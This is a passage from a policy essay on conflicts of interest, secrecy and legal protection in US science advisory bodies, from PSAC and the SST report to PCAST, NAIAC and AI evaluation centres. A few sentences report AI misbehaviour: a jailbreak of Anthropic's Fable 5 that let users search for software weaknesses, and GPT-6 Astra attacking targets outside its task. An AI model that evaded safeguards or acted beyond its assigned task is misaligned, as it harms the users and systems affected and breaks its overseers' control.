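These rules covered the interests of advisers and their employers but barely addressed those of their profession. Kennedy conceded that in some technical fields an agency might find no competent adviser without ties to its contractors. He also accepted that some committees would consist entirely of people whose employers might benefit from their advice, giving the example of university scientists advising on grants to universities. His solution was to keep each scientist from advising on grants to his own employer. A committee of physicists could still recommend a larger budget for physics, even if no member could steer money to his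 own department.

The rules also did not cover the directors of non-profit corporations that did technical work for the Air Force. RAND had received $13.9 million from the Defense Department in the previous fiscal year, and MITRE, which had close ties to MIT, had received $22.8 million. A House subcommittee sent the directors questionnaires about their shareholdings that same month. Auditors paid by AI developers pose a similar problem today, because they do work a government might otherwise do but are not government advisers.

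### Whether the ties bent PSAC's advice

PSAC often opposed weapons that its members' employers would have profited from. In 1959 it advised against putting Nike-Zeus into production, although Bell Laboratories had designed the system and Fisk had just become the laboratories' president. It also opposed the moon landing. Wiesner would have been more enthusiastic about Apollo if he had been trying to benefit MIT, whose Instrumentation Laboratory won one of the first large Apollo contracts in August 1961, to design the spacecraft's guidance system.

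This is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. Universities earned their military money from research, not production, and PSAC usually advised delaying production of a doubtful weapon and continuing to study it. An academic committee could therefore oppose a bomber without reducing its members' laboratory funding. Many scientists also feared that Apollo would take money from better science, so their advice was in line with their professional interests.

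The charge of self-interest is most plausible for research spending, where PSAC was much less sceptical than it was about weapons. But PSAC may have been right to support that spending. In 1959 the economist Richard Nelson, who wasn't seeking money for an accelerator, argued that private companies spend too little on basic research because they can't capture most of its benefits. PSAC's influence on budgets is also hard to measure. The National Science Foundation's budget more than tripled between fiscal years 1957 and 1959, from about $40 million to about $135 million, but Congress was alarmed about Sputnik and might have voted for the money anyway.

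An adviser's interests and expertise can be almost impossible to separate. The Berkner panel, made up mostly of geophysicists, recommended a large programme of geophysical research that greatly benefited their profession. The government also needed the research, and hardly anyone except a geophysicist could have said what to study.

Nobody recorded the advisers' motives, so I infer the influence of their interests from the pattern of their advice. That pattern suggests that personal ties and ties to employers had little effect on PSAC's judgement of weapons, but that the profession's stake in research funding probably made the committee too optimistic about how much research the country should fund. Nobody can say how much too optimistic, since there is no agreed figure for how much physics research the country should have funded.

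### Counting affiliations on the AI committees

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) had 23 members by May 2024, according to its *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024). Eleven worked for companies, including Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, and one ran a software trade association. Six were academics, four led non-profits and one worked for the AFL-CIO.

The report also lists NAIAC recommendations that the Biden administration had taken up. One was a national computing resource for AI research, which helps universities. Another was easier immigration for AI specialists, which helps the companies that hire them. A third was wider use of NIST's framework for managing AI risks, which helps companies that sell software for that purpose, such as Credo AI, whose founder sat on the committee. These may all be good policies, but like PSAC's advice on research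 budgets, they came from people with no obvious reason to look hard for objections.

PCAST has changed much more. Trump re-established it in January 2025, but in February 2026 Foushee (2026) and other members of Congress complained that they could find no recent public record of its membership or work. Trump named the first 13 members on 25 March 2026. In *White House Announces PCAST Members*, Taylor (2026) found only one university scientist among them, the physicist John Martinis. Almost all the others were current or former chief executives of technology companies, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Trump also named the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin.

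| Body | Members counted | Companies, investors and trade groups | Universities | Labour and other non-profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAST, Trump's first term | 15 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| NAIAC, May 2024 | 23 | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| PCAST, first members, March 2026 | 13 | 12 | 1 | 0 |

The type of industry member also changed. Five of the seven industry members in Trump's first term were heads of research or chief technology officers, and Taylor found a similar mix of academics and corporate technical leaders on PCAST under Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden. Under Biden, 20 of the 30 members belonged to the National Academies, the country's main honorary scientific bodies, according to R&D World. The White House said in March that it would add members, up to a total of 24. If university scientists filled all 11 open seats, they would hold half the council, close to their share in Trump's first term.

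### The criticism of PCAST

R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* (2026) argues that all of them stand to gain from AI. Two of them, Larry Ellison and Safra Catz, come from Oracle, which has a five-year agreement worth more than $300 billion to provide OpenAI with computing infrastructure. The Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) calls PCAST a way for its members to lobby the president without hiring lobbyists.

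The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on government, goes too far in also claiming that the members lack technical expertise. Lisa Su, who runs the chip maker AMD, has a doctorate in electrical engineering, and Martinis shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in physics. The group's evidence also suggests that some members hardly needed the council to get access to the administration. Huang had already said in an interview that it was available every time he called. A seat probably gives him more respectability than new influence, because his opinions can now reach the public as scientific advice to the president.

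The case of PCAST's co-chair, David Sacks, shows how the 1962 statute works in practice. He was a special government employee who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency. According to the Revolving Door Project, he and his investment firm said they had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency holdings, but his disclosure still showed at least 449 AI investments. The White House gave him written waivers that let him work on policy in both fields.

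The conflict has become more direct since the Super Intelligence Force asked PCAST for a technical assessment of AI's risks. Meta and Google train frontier models, so Zuckerberg and Brin could be helping to assess the risks of their own companies' products, an opportunity their competitors do not have. Goldman (2026) noted in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* that Trump had left out Elon Musk and Sam Altman, and nobody from Anthropic was among the first members either. Kennedy anticipated this problem in his memorandum and wanted agencies to give every firm in an industry the same information that one firm could get through an employee who served as an adviser.

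Other boards have similar conflicts of interest. Truthout's *Half the Members of Trump's New Pentagon Policy Board* reports that Andreessen also joined the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon, and that at least eight of its 15 members have close ties to the defence industry or foreign governments. Andreessen's firm backs several start-ups with Pentagon contracts.

### Two earlier chairmen with AI investments

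Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its 15 members included Safra Catz of Oracle and senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. As Foushee and her colleagues pointed out in their letter, the commission recommended doubling federal spending on AI research every year, to reach $32 billion by fiscal year 2026. Several members' employers could expect to benefit from that spending.

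The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence held no public meetings during its first year, according to EPIC, a privacy organisation that sued it. In December 2019 Judge McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to dismiss EPIC's claim that the commission had to release records under the Freedom of Information Act (*Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). In June 2020 he ruled that the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) also applied (*EPIC v. AI Commission*, 2020). That ruling required the commission to open its meetings and publish its records without waiting for requests, according to Lawfare.

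Outsiders can hear members' arguments at open meetings without learning what those members own. CNBC reported in 2022, after the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had finished its work, that Eric Schmidt had continued to invest in AI start-ups while he chaired it.

Ian Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, before he took charge of the UK government's AI taskforce in 2023. The government said he had agreed to give up his personal stakes in companies that built foundation models (large general-purpose models) or safety tools for them. This covered the companies his team was most likely to test. Companies that only used such models seem to have fallen outside the agreement, although the government's decisions could affect their value too.

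### The case for having executives

A council without anyone from industry may lack knowledge it needs. PSAC's most embarrassing technical gap, the lack of a seismologist in 1958, had nothing to do with anyone's finances. Fisk led the Western experts at Geneva while he worked for Bell Laboratories, and few people objected. The case for including people from industry is stronger in AI, because developers keep so much of their work secret. An executive may know what a company will release next year, how much computing power it has bought and which safety measures would be cheap to adopt.

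The need for industrial knowledge is mainly a reason to appoint people who do or supervise the technical work. A head of research can explain why a model evaded a safeguard, while a chief executive is more likely to know about the company's strategy, where the conflict of interest is also greatest. Earlier versions of PCAST got industrial knowledge from heads of research without filling the council with company owners.

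### What each remedy can do

Disclosure takes little effort, and it lets a president or a reader discount advice from an interested party. Kennedy's version helped only the agency, because its lawyers kept the lists. Even public disclosure can make advice more biased. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were high. When these advisers had to disclose this, their suggestions rose by about a fifth, and the guessers did not discount them enough. Students guessing the value of coins are very different from a White House council, but the result is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

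Recusal, or staying out of decisions that affect one's own interests, works well when few members have a conflict, but on PCAST it would remove most of the relevant knowledge. If Zuckerberg and Brin withdrew from the assessment of AI risks, the council would still include Andreessen, whose firm has a stake in OpenAI, and Huang, Su, Ellison, Catz and Michael Dell, whose companies sell chips, servers or computing power for AI. If those six also withdrew, five of the original 13 members would be left. Their specialities are nuclear reactors, fusion, agricultural technology, cryptocurrency and quantum computing.

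Divestment suits someone like Hogarth, who could sell a few shares and keep his expertise, but Zuckerberg can't reasonably sell control of Meta to join a part-time council. Selling shares also doesn't address conflicts arising from a job the adviser expects to return to, as Killian returned to MIT, or from past loyalties, which a critic might suspect in Collin Burns, the former Anthropic researcher who briefly ran CAISI.

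FACA requires balanced membership, but this is hard to enforce. The National Academies, which advise the government through committees of experts, have had to follow rules on conflicts and balance since 1997. They may appoint someone with a direct conflict only if they need that person's expertise and can't find it elsewhere. CSPI, a consumer advocacy group, examined their panels and found serious breaches of both rules. Balancing a committee by employer also leaves out people who would lose from the advice. NAIAC's members came from companies, universities and a trade union, but all of them could favour more spending on AI. PSAC's research proposals at least had to be approved by the Budget Bureau, whose job was to look for reasons against spending.

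The most promising remedy is to keep developers out of judgements on their own products and their rivals'. Kennedy's memorandum offers a way to do this without losing their knowledge, by distinguishing advisers, who serve as independent individuals, from representatives, who openly speak for a company or an industry. For the risk assessment, Zuckerberg and Brin could send their research chiefs to give evidence and correct factual mistakes, while people with no stake in any developer would write the conclusions. PCAST would first have to appoint such people or borrow them from universities and the national laboratories.

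Outside reviewers could then check the draft. After an Academy committee produced a misleading report on damage from sonic booms, the National Academy of Sciences set up a special committee in 1971 to review potentially controversial reports. According to *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, the new committee's reviews led to substantial improvements several times in its first few years. Reviewers of an AI report would need access to the evidence behind it, including whatever the developers had shown the council in confidence.

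## Publishing advice or keeping it confidential

PSAC published little of its work. Its members advised the president in confidence, and the White House released a report only if the president agreed. Confidentiality made it safer for presidents to ask about decisions they had not yet made. Kennedy could hear PSAC's case against a moon landing, reject it and announce Apollo without having to debate his own advisers in front of Congress. The scientists gave up arguing in public in return for a hearing before the decision, when they still had some chance of changing it.

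Presidents did release some reports. In March 1958 Eisenhower published *Introduction to Outer Space*, a short PSAC booklet on what satellites could do, when he wanted to calm the public after Sputnik. In May 1963 Kennedy published *Use of Pesticides*, in which a PSAC panel largely supported the biologist Rachel Carson's warnings about DDT and similar chemicals. Kennedy had already promised to look into her claims. Because presidents chose what to release, the published reports probably make PSAC look more agreeable than it was.

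Confidentiality also let officials misdescribe the advice, as the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel showed in *Advice and Dissent* (1974). In September 1967, McNamara announced a light missile defence against China and argued against building a heavy one to counter the Soviet Union, naming seven past and present science advisers and Pentagon research directors who all opposed the heavy system. He left out that six of the seven had also opposed the light one. Under Nixon, John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, cited a confidential committee report as support for the next version of the system. Sidney Drell, a physicist on that committee, objected that Foster had implied recommendations the committee never made.

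Primack and von Hippel argued that an adviser had to work out whether officials wanted his advice or only his name. If he resigned over this, the government also lost his expertise.

Some advisers partly avoided the choice between publishing their advice and keeping it confidential. In March 1968 Bethe and Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who served on PSAC, published an article in *Scientific American* on how an attacker could defeat a missile defence. Garwin, in *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"*, calls it a "physics-based public summary" of their work on PSAC panels. Other physicists could check the argument, and the two men did not have to reveal what they had told the president.

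### Garwin's report on the supersonic transport

The supersonic transport, or SST, was a planned American airliner that would fly at more than twice the speed of sound. In 1963 Kennedy committed the government to paying for its development. By early 1969 the design weight had grown from 350,000 pounds to 750,000, and the expected sonic boom had grown with it. Nixon asked DuBridge, his science adviser, for an independent assessment, and DuBridge assigned it to a panel led by Garwin. The panel's final report is dated 30 March 1969 and is listed in the Federation of American Scientists' archive of Garwin's papers. The panel recommended that the government end the development contracts and stop supporting the prototype.

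A committee of officials from several departments reviewed the SST at the same time, and its working panels were also highly critical. One member, the economist Hendrik Houthakker, accused the Transportation Department of distorting his panel's views in a draft, according to American Heritage's *Here Comes Superplane*. Nixon approved the programme anyway in September 1969 because he wanted the United States to keep its lead in air transport.

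Representative Henry Reuss of Wisconsin got the officials' papers released that autumn, but they made almost no difference to the next vote. Congress approved the money by its usual large majority. The White House refused to release Garwin's report. In April 1970 DuBridge wrote to Reuss that it would be "unfortunate to leave the impression" that the report was highly critical of the SST, although the panel had recommended cancelling the project.

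DuBridge himself had privately advised against the SST in March 1969. Primack and von Hippel report that a year later he wrote to Senator William Proxmire that he now shared the president's faith in American industry, and that he told another member of Congress, "I am a soldier." Because he was both the president's confidential adviser and a public spokesman for the administration, he could not speak honestly in public about the SST without disclosing his private advice.

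The White House did not keep all of Garwin's work secret. He also chaired a PSAC panel on air traffic control, and FAS lists the panel's 200-page report of March 1971 as available from the government's technical report service. That report did not contradict a decision the president had already announced.

After DuBridge mentioned the SST panel in public, several congressional committees invited Garwin to testify. He relied on unclassified information about the aircraft and did not hand over the report. He said the Federal Aviation Administration had relaxed the contract each time Boeing missed a specification. He also said one SST would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together, which anyone who knew the two noise levels could check. The SST would reach 125 on a decibel scale of perceived noise, and the limit for the jumbo jets was 108. Every 10 decibels is a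 tenfold increase in sound power, so a gap of 17 is a factor of 10^1.7, or about 50.

Garwin's testimony angered the White House, and Nixon's aides had some reason to object. A president who expects his advisers to oppose him before Congress may stop asking them awkward questions. But Garwin spoke only after Nixon had decided, and by then the administration was giving Congress a misleading account of the advice it had received.

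In 1970 the House approved the SST's funding by only 176 votes to 172, and in December the Senate rejected it by 52 to 41. Congress ended the programme in March 1971. Garwin's contribution is hard to judge. The historian David Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, credits a protest movement against sonic booms. William Shurcliff, who led that movement's main organisation in his spare time, used only public information. Outsiders could therefore win without the secret report, but members of Congress had to vote without seeing the findings of a publicly funded panel.

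### The ruling in Soucie v. David

Gary Soucie of Friends of the Earth and Lloyd Tupling of the Sierra Club, another environmental group, sued for the report under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966. The act lets anyone request the records of a federal agency, with nine exemptions. A district judge dismissed the case because he considered the science office, OST, part of the president's staff rather than an agency. The federal appeals court in Washington reversed that decision on 13 April 1971, a few weeks after Congress ended the SST.

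In *Gary A. Soucie et al., Appellants v. Edward E. David, Jr* (1971), Chief Judge David Bazelon concluded that the Office of Science and Technology (OST) was an agency and that an evaluation of the supersonic transport (SST) was one of its records, even though the president had asked for the evaluation. He treated an agency as a unit with substantial independent authority over specific functions. He wrote that if OST had only advised the president, that might have suggested it was just presidential staff. But the 1962 reorganisation that created OST also gave it the job of evaluating federal research programmes, which Congress had earlier assigned to the National Science Foundation. Congress had also expected OST to answer its questions, and in 1967 OST had published a notice telling the public how to request its records.

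The court told the district judge to read the report in private and decide whether any of the exemptions applied, rather than ordering OST to release it. The most relevant exemption protects internal memoranda, so that officials can exchange advice and opinions frankly. Bazelon held that it does not protect facts unless they are "inextricably intertwined" with the policy discussion. Other exemptions cover trade secrets and national defence. Judge Malcolm Wilkey agreed with the result but defended confidentiality, arguing that officials need frank advice and that the president remains responsible for his decision whether the advice was good or bad.

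Edward David, who had replaced DuBridge as science adviser, released the report on 17 August 1971, before the district judge could review it. Garwin's panel had finished its work more than 28 months earlier. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report release moots Soucie v. David* (1971), David wrote that he wanted to dispel the impression that the government was hiding facts. The judge dismissed the case on 30 August.

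The ruling did not help people who wanted classified reports. In November 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court heard a case about nine documents on a nuclear test at Amchitka Island in Alaska. Some of them, including an OST report, were classified as secret. In January 1973 the court ruled that judges could not inspect classified documents to separate the secret parts from the rest. Congress changed the law in 1974 to allow inspection, but judges still usually accept the government's judgement about what is secret.

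Bazelon's distinction between an agency and presidential staff affects whether the public can request CAISI's records. The Freedom of Information Act covers CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, and also covers OSTP. If CAISI's evaluators moved to a White House unit whose only job was to advise the president, the act might not cover their new records, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that it does not apply to such units.

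### Open meetings under FACA

In October 1972 Congress extended openness from documents to meetings by passing the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). An advisory committee must announce its meetings in the Federal Register, normally at least 15 days ahead, hold them in public with a federal official present, and keep minutes. Its members must represent a fair balance of views, and it ends after two years unless the government renews it or a statute says otherwise. More than 1,000 advisory groups operated under the act in 2025, according to The Fulcrum's *Federal AI Advisory Committee Disbanded Under Trump’s Executive Order* (2025).

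FACA lets officials close a meeting to discuss classified information or trade secrets, so PSAC could still have discussed weapons in private. The law exempts committees that advise the CIA or the Federal Reserve, and groups made up entirely of federal officials. A small working group that reports only to its parent committee can also generally meet in private. PSAC's history provides almost no evidence of how well a presidential committee works under these rules, because FACA took effect in January 1973, the month Nixon announced PSAC's abolition.

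The rules could push frank advice out of public meetings. FACA applies to groups that advise collectively, so an official can telephone five experts separately without triggering it. A committee can also let a working group argue over a draft in private and use the public meeting only to approve the result. The people who shaped the 2026 decision on Anthropic's models, including several business leaders, did not need a committee to reach the president. Presidents had always consulted friends informally, but FACA gives officials another reason to seek advice that way.

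The Super Intelligence Force can probably avoid FACA. In a 2005 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the act does not cover a group of officials as long as no outsider has a vote or a veto. The Force could therefore consult Sacks and Rice in private if it gave them neither. PCAST falls under FACA, so it will have to discuss its assessment of AI risks in public unless officials have a legal reason to close the meeting.

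### What the AI bodies publish

NAIAC has done most of its work in public. An older page about it, *National AI Advisory Committee*, lists 18 numbered meetings and briefings between May 2022 and May 2024, each with a Federal Register notice, and 18 sets of recommendations. In one set, from November 2023, the committee called for better monitoring of AI risks through reports of harmful incidents. The Super Intelligence Force gave Emil Michael a similar task three years later. Nobody has shown that the Force used the earlier proposal, but anyone could read it, even after most of the members who wrote it had left the committee. However, a committee that meets in public cannot easily warn the president about a particular company's unreleased model.

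Before June 2026, CAISSI published some of its model assessments, including two on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That month, officials including Cairncross told it to pause publication while the administration put the new executive order into effect. Some officials saw the order as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain control over model testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The White House had already made CAISSI take down its announcement of new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

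The halt worried people in both parties. On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISSI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published tests help other researchers, and that CAISSI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Budd supported a larger role for the NSA in testing but did not think this required CAISSI to stop publishing.

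CAISSI published again on 17 July, when, according to NIST (2026), it released its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Later that month it published a joint study with its British counterpart, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). AP reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which was a fair description only of the months after July. In late November the news item on NIST's page for CAISSI was still the GLM-5.2 assessment.

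Officials may therefore have been more willing to publish results on Chinese models than on American ones. Two documents are thin evidence, and the earlier DeepSeek assessments also concerned Chinese models. Even the assessments of Chinese models had become narrower. On 13 August Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about reports that CAISSI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in these models. Under the administration's 2025 AI plan, the centre was supposed to study such propaganda and censorship and publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna also asked why the administration had blocked CAISSI's reports, and requested an answer by 1 September.

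UK AISI announced in early 2024 that it would publish only some of its results and keep details of its methods confidential, so that developers could not tailor their models to its tests. In May 2024 it published scores for five models, identified only by colours. By July 2026 it was naming open models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and comparing them with results from internal tests it had run in 2025. Readers can't tell how many results it has withheld, or whether those are more alarming than the published ones. But it has kept publishing, and its results on GPT-6 Astra show that it will release unflattering findings about a leading American developer.

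### The security case and its costs

Withholding results protects test questions and hacking methods, and it may also keep developers cooperative. CAISI tests models only with the developer's consent, so a company that expects public embarrassment may offer less access next time.

An agency can still publish some of its findings. The 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much CAISSI could publish. It rated the model's overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber capabilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. A chart places the models on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher would solve it about 91 per cent of the time. Companies and foreign governments can use such results to plan their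 defences, and publishing them doesn't reveal how to attack a computer.

The dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 shows what the public loses without published tests. Three days after the model's release, the government barred non-US citizens from using it, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let users search for weaknesses in software. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave no more help than other public models did. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had improved its safeguards. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and the administration had been feuding with the company. A published CAISSI assessment could have helped outsiders decide whom to believe, but officials had just told the centre to stop publishing.

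Governments also withhold results for reasons unrelated to security. In October 2024 researchers at a conference in Virginia found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, in an exercise NIST helped organise. NIST finished a report but did not publish it after the change of administration, according to MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025). MPost attributes this to possible conflicts with the new administration's policies. If that is right, withholding the report deprived researchers and companies of a study meant to help them test their own systems, without making anyone safer.

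### Publishing findings but not advice

As a compromise, the government could publish the findings but keep recommendations and any dangerous details confidential. This resembles Bazelon's distinction between facts and recommendations, except that the government would publish without waiting for a request or a lawsuit.

This rule would have worked fairly well for the SST. In 1969 the White House could have released Garwin's figures on noise and cost, minus any Boeing trade secrets, and kept the recommendation to cancel private. Readers would have guessed what the panel thought. But Nixon's stated reason for backing the SST was American leadership in aviation, so he could have accepted the figures and still defended his decision.

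The rule would not have worked for Kistiakowsky's review of the nuclear war plan, because the findings were secret. In such cases, Congress can sometimes read the findings in the public's place. In August 2026 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration how it decides to limit access to advanced AI models, and requested an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary. People with clearances could then check whether the public part fairly summarized the secret one.

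Most findings about AI models are closer to the SST case. UK AISI could publish how often GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task without publishing the attacks. Jailbreaks are harder to report safely, because attackers who learn even that one exists know where to look. Security researchers who find a software flaw commonly give the company about 90 days to fix it before they publish. Anthropic and the government dealt with the Fable jailbreak in less than three weeks, so an assessment could have come out in July. Waiting doesn't help with an open model, so the testers of Kimi K3 were sensible to publish their findings before the planned release of its weights.

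Officials could still quote private advice selectively, as McNamara did. An official who cites confidential advice to support a decision should therefore have to release all the advice on that decision. In 1975 the Supreme Court adopted a similar but narrower principle for the Freedom of Information Act, holding that an agency can't withhold an internal memorandum after expressly adopting it as the basis for a final decision. A broader version would have forced McNamara to admit that his experts opposed both missile defences.

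The hardest question is who decides which details are dangerous. The Garwin report would have embarrassed the people who withheld it. Under the June 2026 order, the director of the NSA decides when to share the government's assessments with developers and researchers. The NSA probably knows better than anyone what would help an attacker, but it has little reason to value publication. CAISSI could write the public version and give the NSA a week to remove specific passages, with written reasons that congressional committees could read. If the NSA missed the deadline, CAISSI would publish, so delay would no longer favour secrecy. It did in the case of the SST, when Soucie got his report five months after Congress had cancelled the aircraft.

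## Legal protection against a hostile president

Garwin's testimony on the supersonic transport was the second public fight between Nixon and scientists who had served on PSAC or its panels. The first, over missile defence, began within weeks of Nixon taking office.

### How PSAC ended

On 14 March 1969 Nixon announced Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system. It would reuse the radars and interceptors of McNamara's light defence against China, but its main purpose would be to protect American missile silos rather than cities. That spring Killian, Kistiakowsky, York and Bethe questioned or opposed ABM deployment before a Senate subcommittee, and Wiesner co-edited a book against it.

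Part of their case was technical. A city needs protection from every warhead, but a country that loses some of its silos can still retaliate, so a cheap, partial defence is enough for silos. Safeguard relied on a few large, expensive radars that were much easier to destroy than the silos. An attacker could disable the interceptors by hitting the radars first.

The Pentagon tried to show that scientists supported Safeguard, its missile-defence system, but the attempt went badly. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, told senators that he had consulted Panofsky, the physicist who directed the Stanford accelerator. Panofsky then testified against the system and explained that the consultation had been a chance meeting at San Francisco airport. In August an amendment to stop Safeguard failed in the Senate on a 50–50 vote.

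PSAC's private advice was also unwelcome. In January 1970 a member of Kissinger's staff summarised a report from the chairman of PSAC's panel on strategic weapons (Lynn (1970), in *PSAC Strategic Military Panel Comments on Minuteman ABM Defense*). The panel thought the Soviet Union might be able to mount a sophisticated attack on American missiles by the late 1970s. It also thought a system built from Safeguard's parts would do worse against such an attack than alternatives the Army was already studying. So PSAC objected to defending missile silos with equipment designed for cities, but not to defending silos in general.

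Most of the public critics had left PSAC years earlier and spoke as private citizens. Stever, who took over the title of science adviser in 1973, writes that they were only "ostensibly" speaking as private citizens, and Nixon's staff probably agreed. He cites their attacks on the ABM and the supersonic transport as an immediate reason for PSAC's abolition.

After his re-election in November 1972, Nixon asked for resignations throughout his administration. PSAC's members offered theirs as a formality. Nixon accepted them and appointed nobody new, according to the Congressional Research Service. He could end PSAC this way because no law required it to exist.

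The science office, OST, had a firmer legal basis. Kennedy had created it in 1962 with a reorganization plan, a proposal to rearrange agencies that became law unless either house of Congress voted it down within 60 days. Nixon needed another plan to undo it, and he sent one to Congress on 26 January 1973. Neither house objected. *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973* (Statutes at Large, 1973) moved all of OST's legal functions to the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF).

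### Dissent, lost usefulness or a staff cut

Nixon's official reason for abolishing OST was that the government no longer needed it. In his message to Congress, reprinted in the U.S. Code (2010), he said that the government's scientific capability had grown markedly over the previous decade with OST's help. This was true, but PSAC and OST existed to check the agencies' proposals, and better engineers can also help an agency make a stronger case for a weapon it should not build.

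Killian made a similar point in written answers to a House committee in August 1974 (held in the same Ford Library folder as Whitehead 1974). He wanted someone with no stake in the rivalry between the armed services to evaluate expensive new weapons. Stever, the science adviser, could not do this because he did not deal with defence. Stever also reported to the secretary of the Treasury, which Killian called "quite anomalous".

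A general cut in White House staff is a better explanation. The same reorganization plan abolished the Office of Emergency Preparedness and the National Aeronautics and Space Council, neither of which had campaigned against the president. But a staff cut explains the end of OST, which had salaried staff and offices, better than the end of PSAC, whose eighteen part-time members cost very little.

Dissent explains PSAC's end better, though the timing doesn't fit neatly. Nearly four years passed between the ABM hearings and the abolition, and in 1970 Nixon replaced DuBridge when he could have left the post empty. HuffPost's *When A President Banishes Science From The White House* describes Nixon as increasingly dismissive of scientists' advice until David's resignation gave him a chance to abolish PSAC. Most likely, Nixon was going to cut his staff anyway, and the public fights made the scientists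 an easy choice. If so, a statute might have saved the office, because Nixon would have had to defend abolishing it separately, but it would not have made him listen to the scientists.

### What the 1976 act restored

The National Academy of Sciences asked Killian to lead a committee on what should replace OST. The committee proposed a council inside the president's office, with Senate-confirmed members and a staff of 25 to 30. Philip Handler, the Academy's president, wrote in August 1974 that Gerald Ford, while still vice president, had told him and Killian in June that he would recommend signing a bill to create such a council. Killian urged Ford to appoint a science adviser immediately and leave legislation for later.

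Ford signed the National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act on 11 May 1976. It created OSTP with a single director instead of the proposed council, and let the president name up to four associate directors. The Senate must confirm the director and the associate directors. The act also repealed the part of Nixon's plan that had moved OST's functions to the NSF, according to the annotated text in Chan Robles' *Executive Office of the President*.

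The office has survived every president since, but the next president, Jimmy Carter, abolished the committee of outsiders that the act had established, the President's Committee on Science and Technology. He did so through a reorganization plan, printed in the Federal Register (1977) that October, which also abolished two other bodies from the same act. Carter was not hostile to scientists and kept a science adviser, but he had a legal power to abolish statutory bodies as well as informal ones. Congress let that power lapse at the end of 1984, so a statute now gives better protection against abolition than it did then.

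The act also left much to the president. The president decides whether the director also becomes an assistant to the president, a rank that usually brings better access. Bill Clinton and Barack Obama gave their directors that rank, but George W. Bush did not. A president can also leave the director's job vacant. Trump had named nobody by August 2017, and the Senate did not confirm his first director until January 2019.

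Congress did gain the power to require the director of OSTP to testify, whereas an assistant to the president may refuse. When one person holds both jobs, it is unclear which rule applies, and this may depend on the subject of the testimony. A president who wants to keep the scientific advice he receives private therefore has a reason to rely on the assistant's role, and the act cannot prevent this.

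### Abolishing a body

A government can abolish an advisory body, remove its members, cut off its money or stop it from reporting. A statute protects mainly against abolition, the one outsiders can most easily see.

According to NPR (2026), the Trump administration had ended or suspended more than 100 federal advisory committees by July 2026, out of a little over 1,000. *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026) reported that the administration had also dismissed hundreds of experts. Presidents don't always cut committees out of hostility. In February 1993 Clinton told agencies to end at least a third of the committees that no statute required, to save money.

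Two of the committees that disappeared in 2025 advised on AI. The Department of Homeland Security set up its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in April 2024, with 22 members including Altman, Amodei and Huang. On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden order behind it, and the acting secretary ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. A month later the General Services Administration, which manages federal buying, ended a committee of 20 that had just begun to study how agencies could use AI responsibly. FACA regulates committees but does not require any particular one to exist. The Fulcrum nonetheless calls the General Services Administration's committee statutory, apparently because FACA applied to it.

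CAISSI has no statute of its own either, so officials could rename it twice. The order behind the second change applies only to non-statutory documents, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains, so it could change CAISSI's name but not NAIAC's. A new name does little harm by itself, but the first change came with a move away from safety as the centre's purpose. Officials later removed "safety" from the name of the centre's consortium of about 280 organisations too, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

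A law that set out CAISSI's duties would make that kind of change harder. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill, which would write the centre into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). UK AISI has no statute either, but one would protect it less, because a prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal a law.

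### Removing the members

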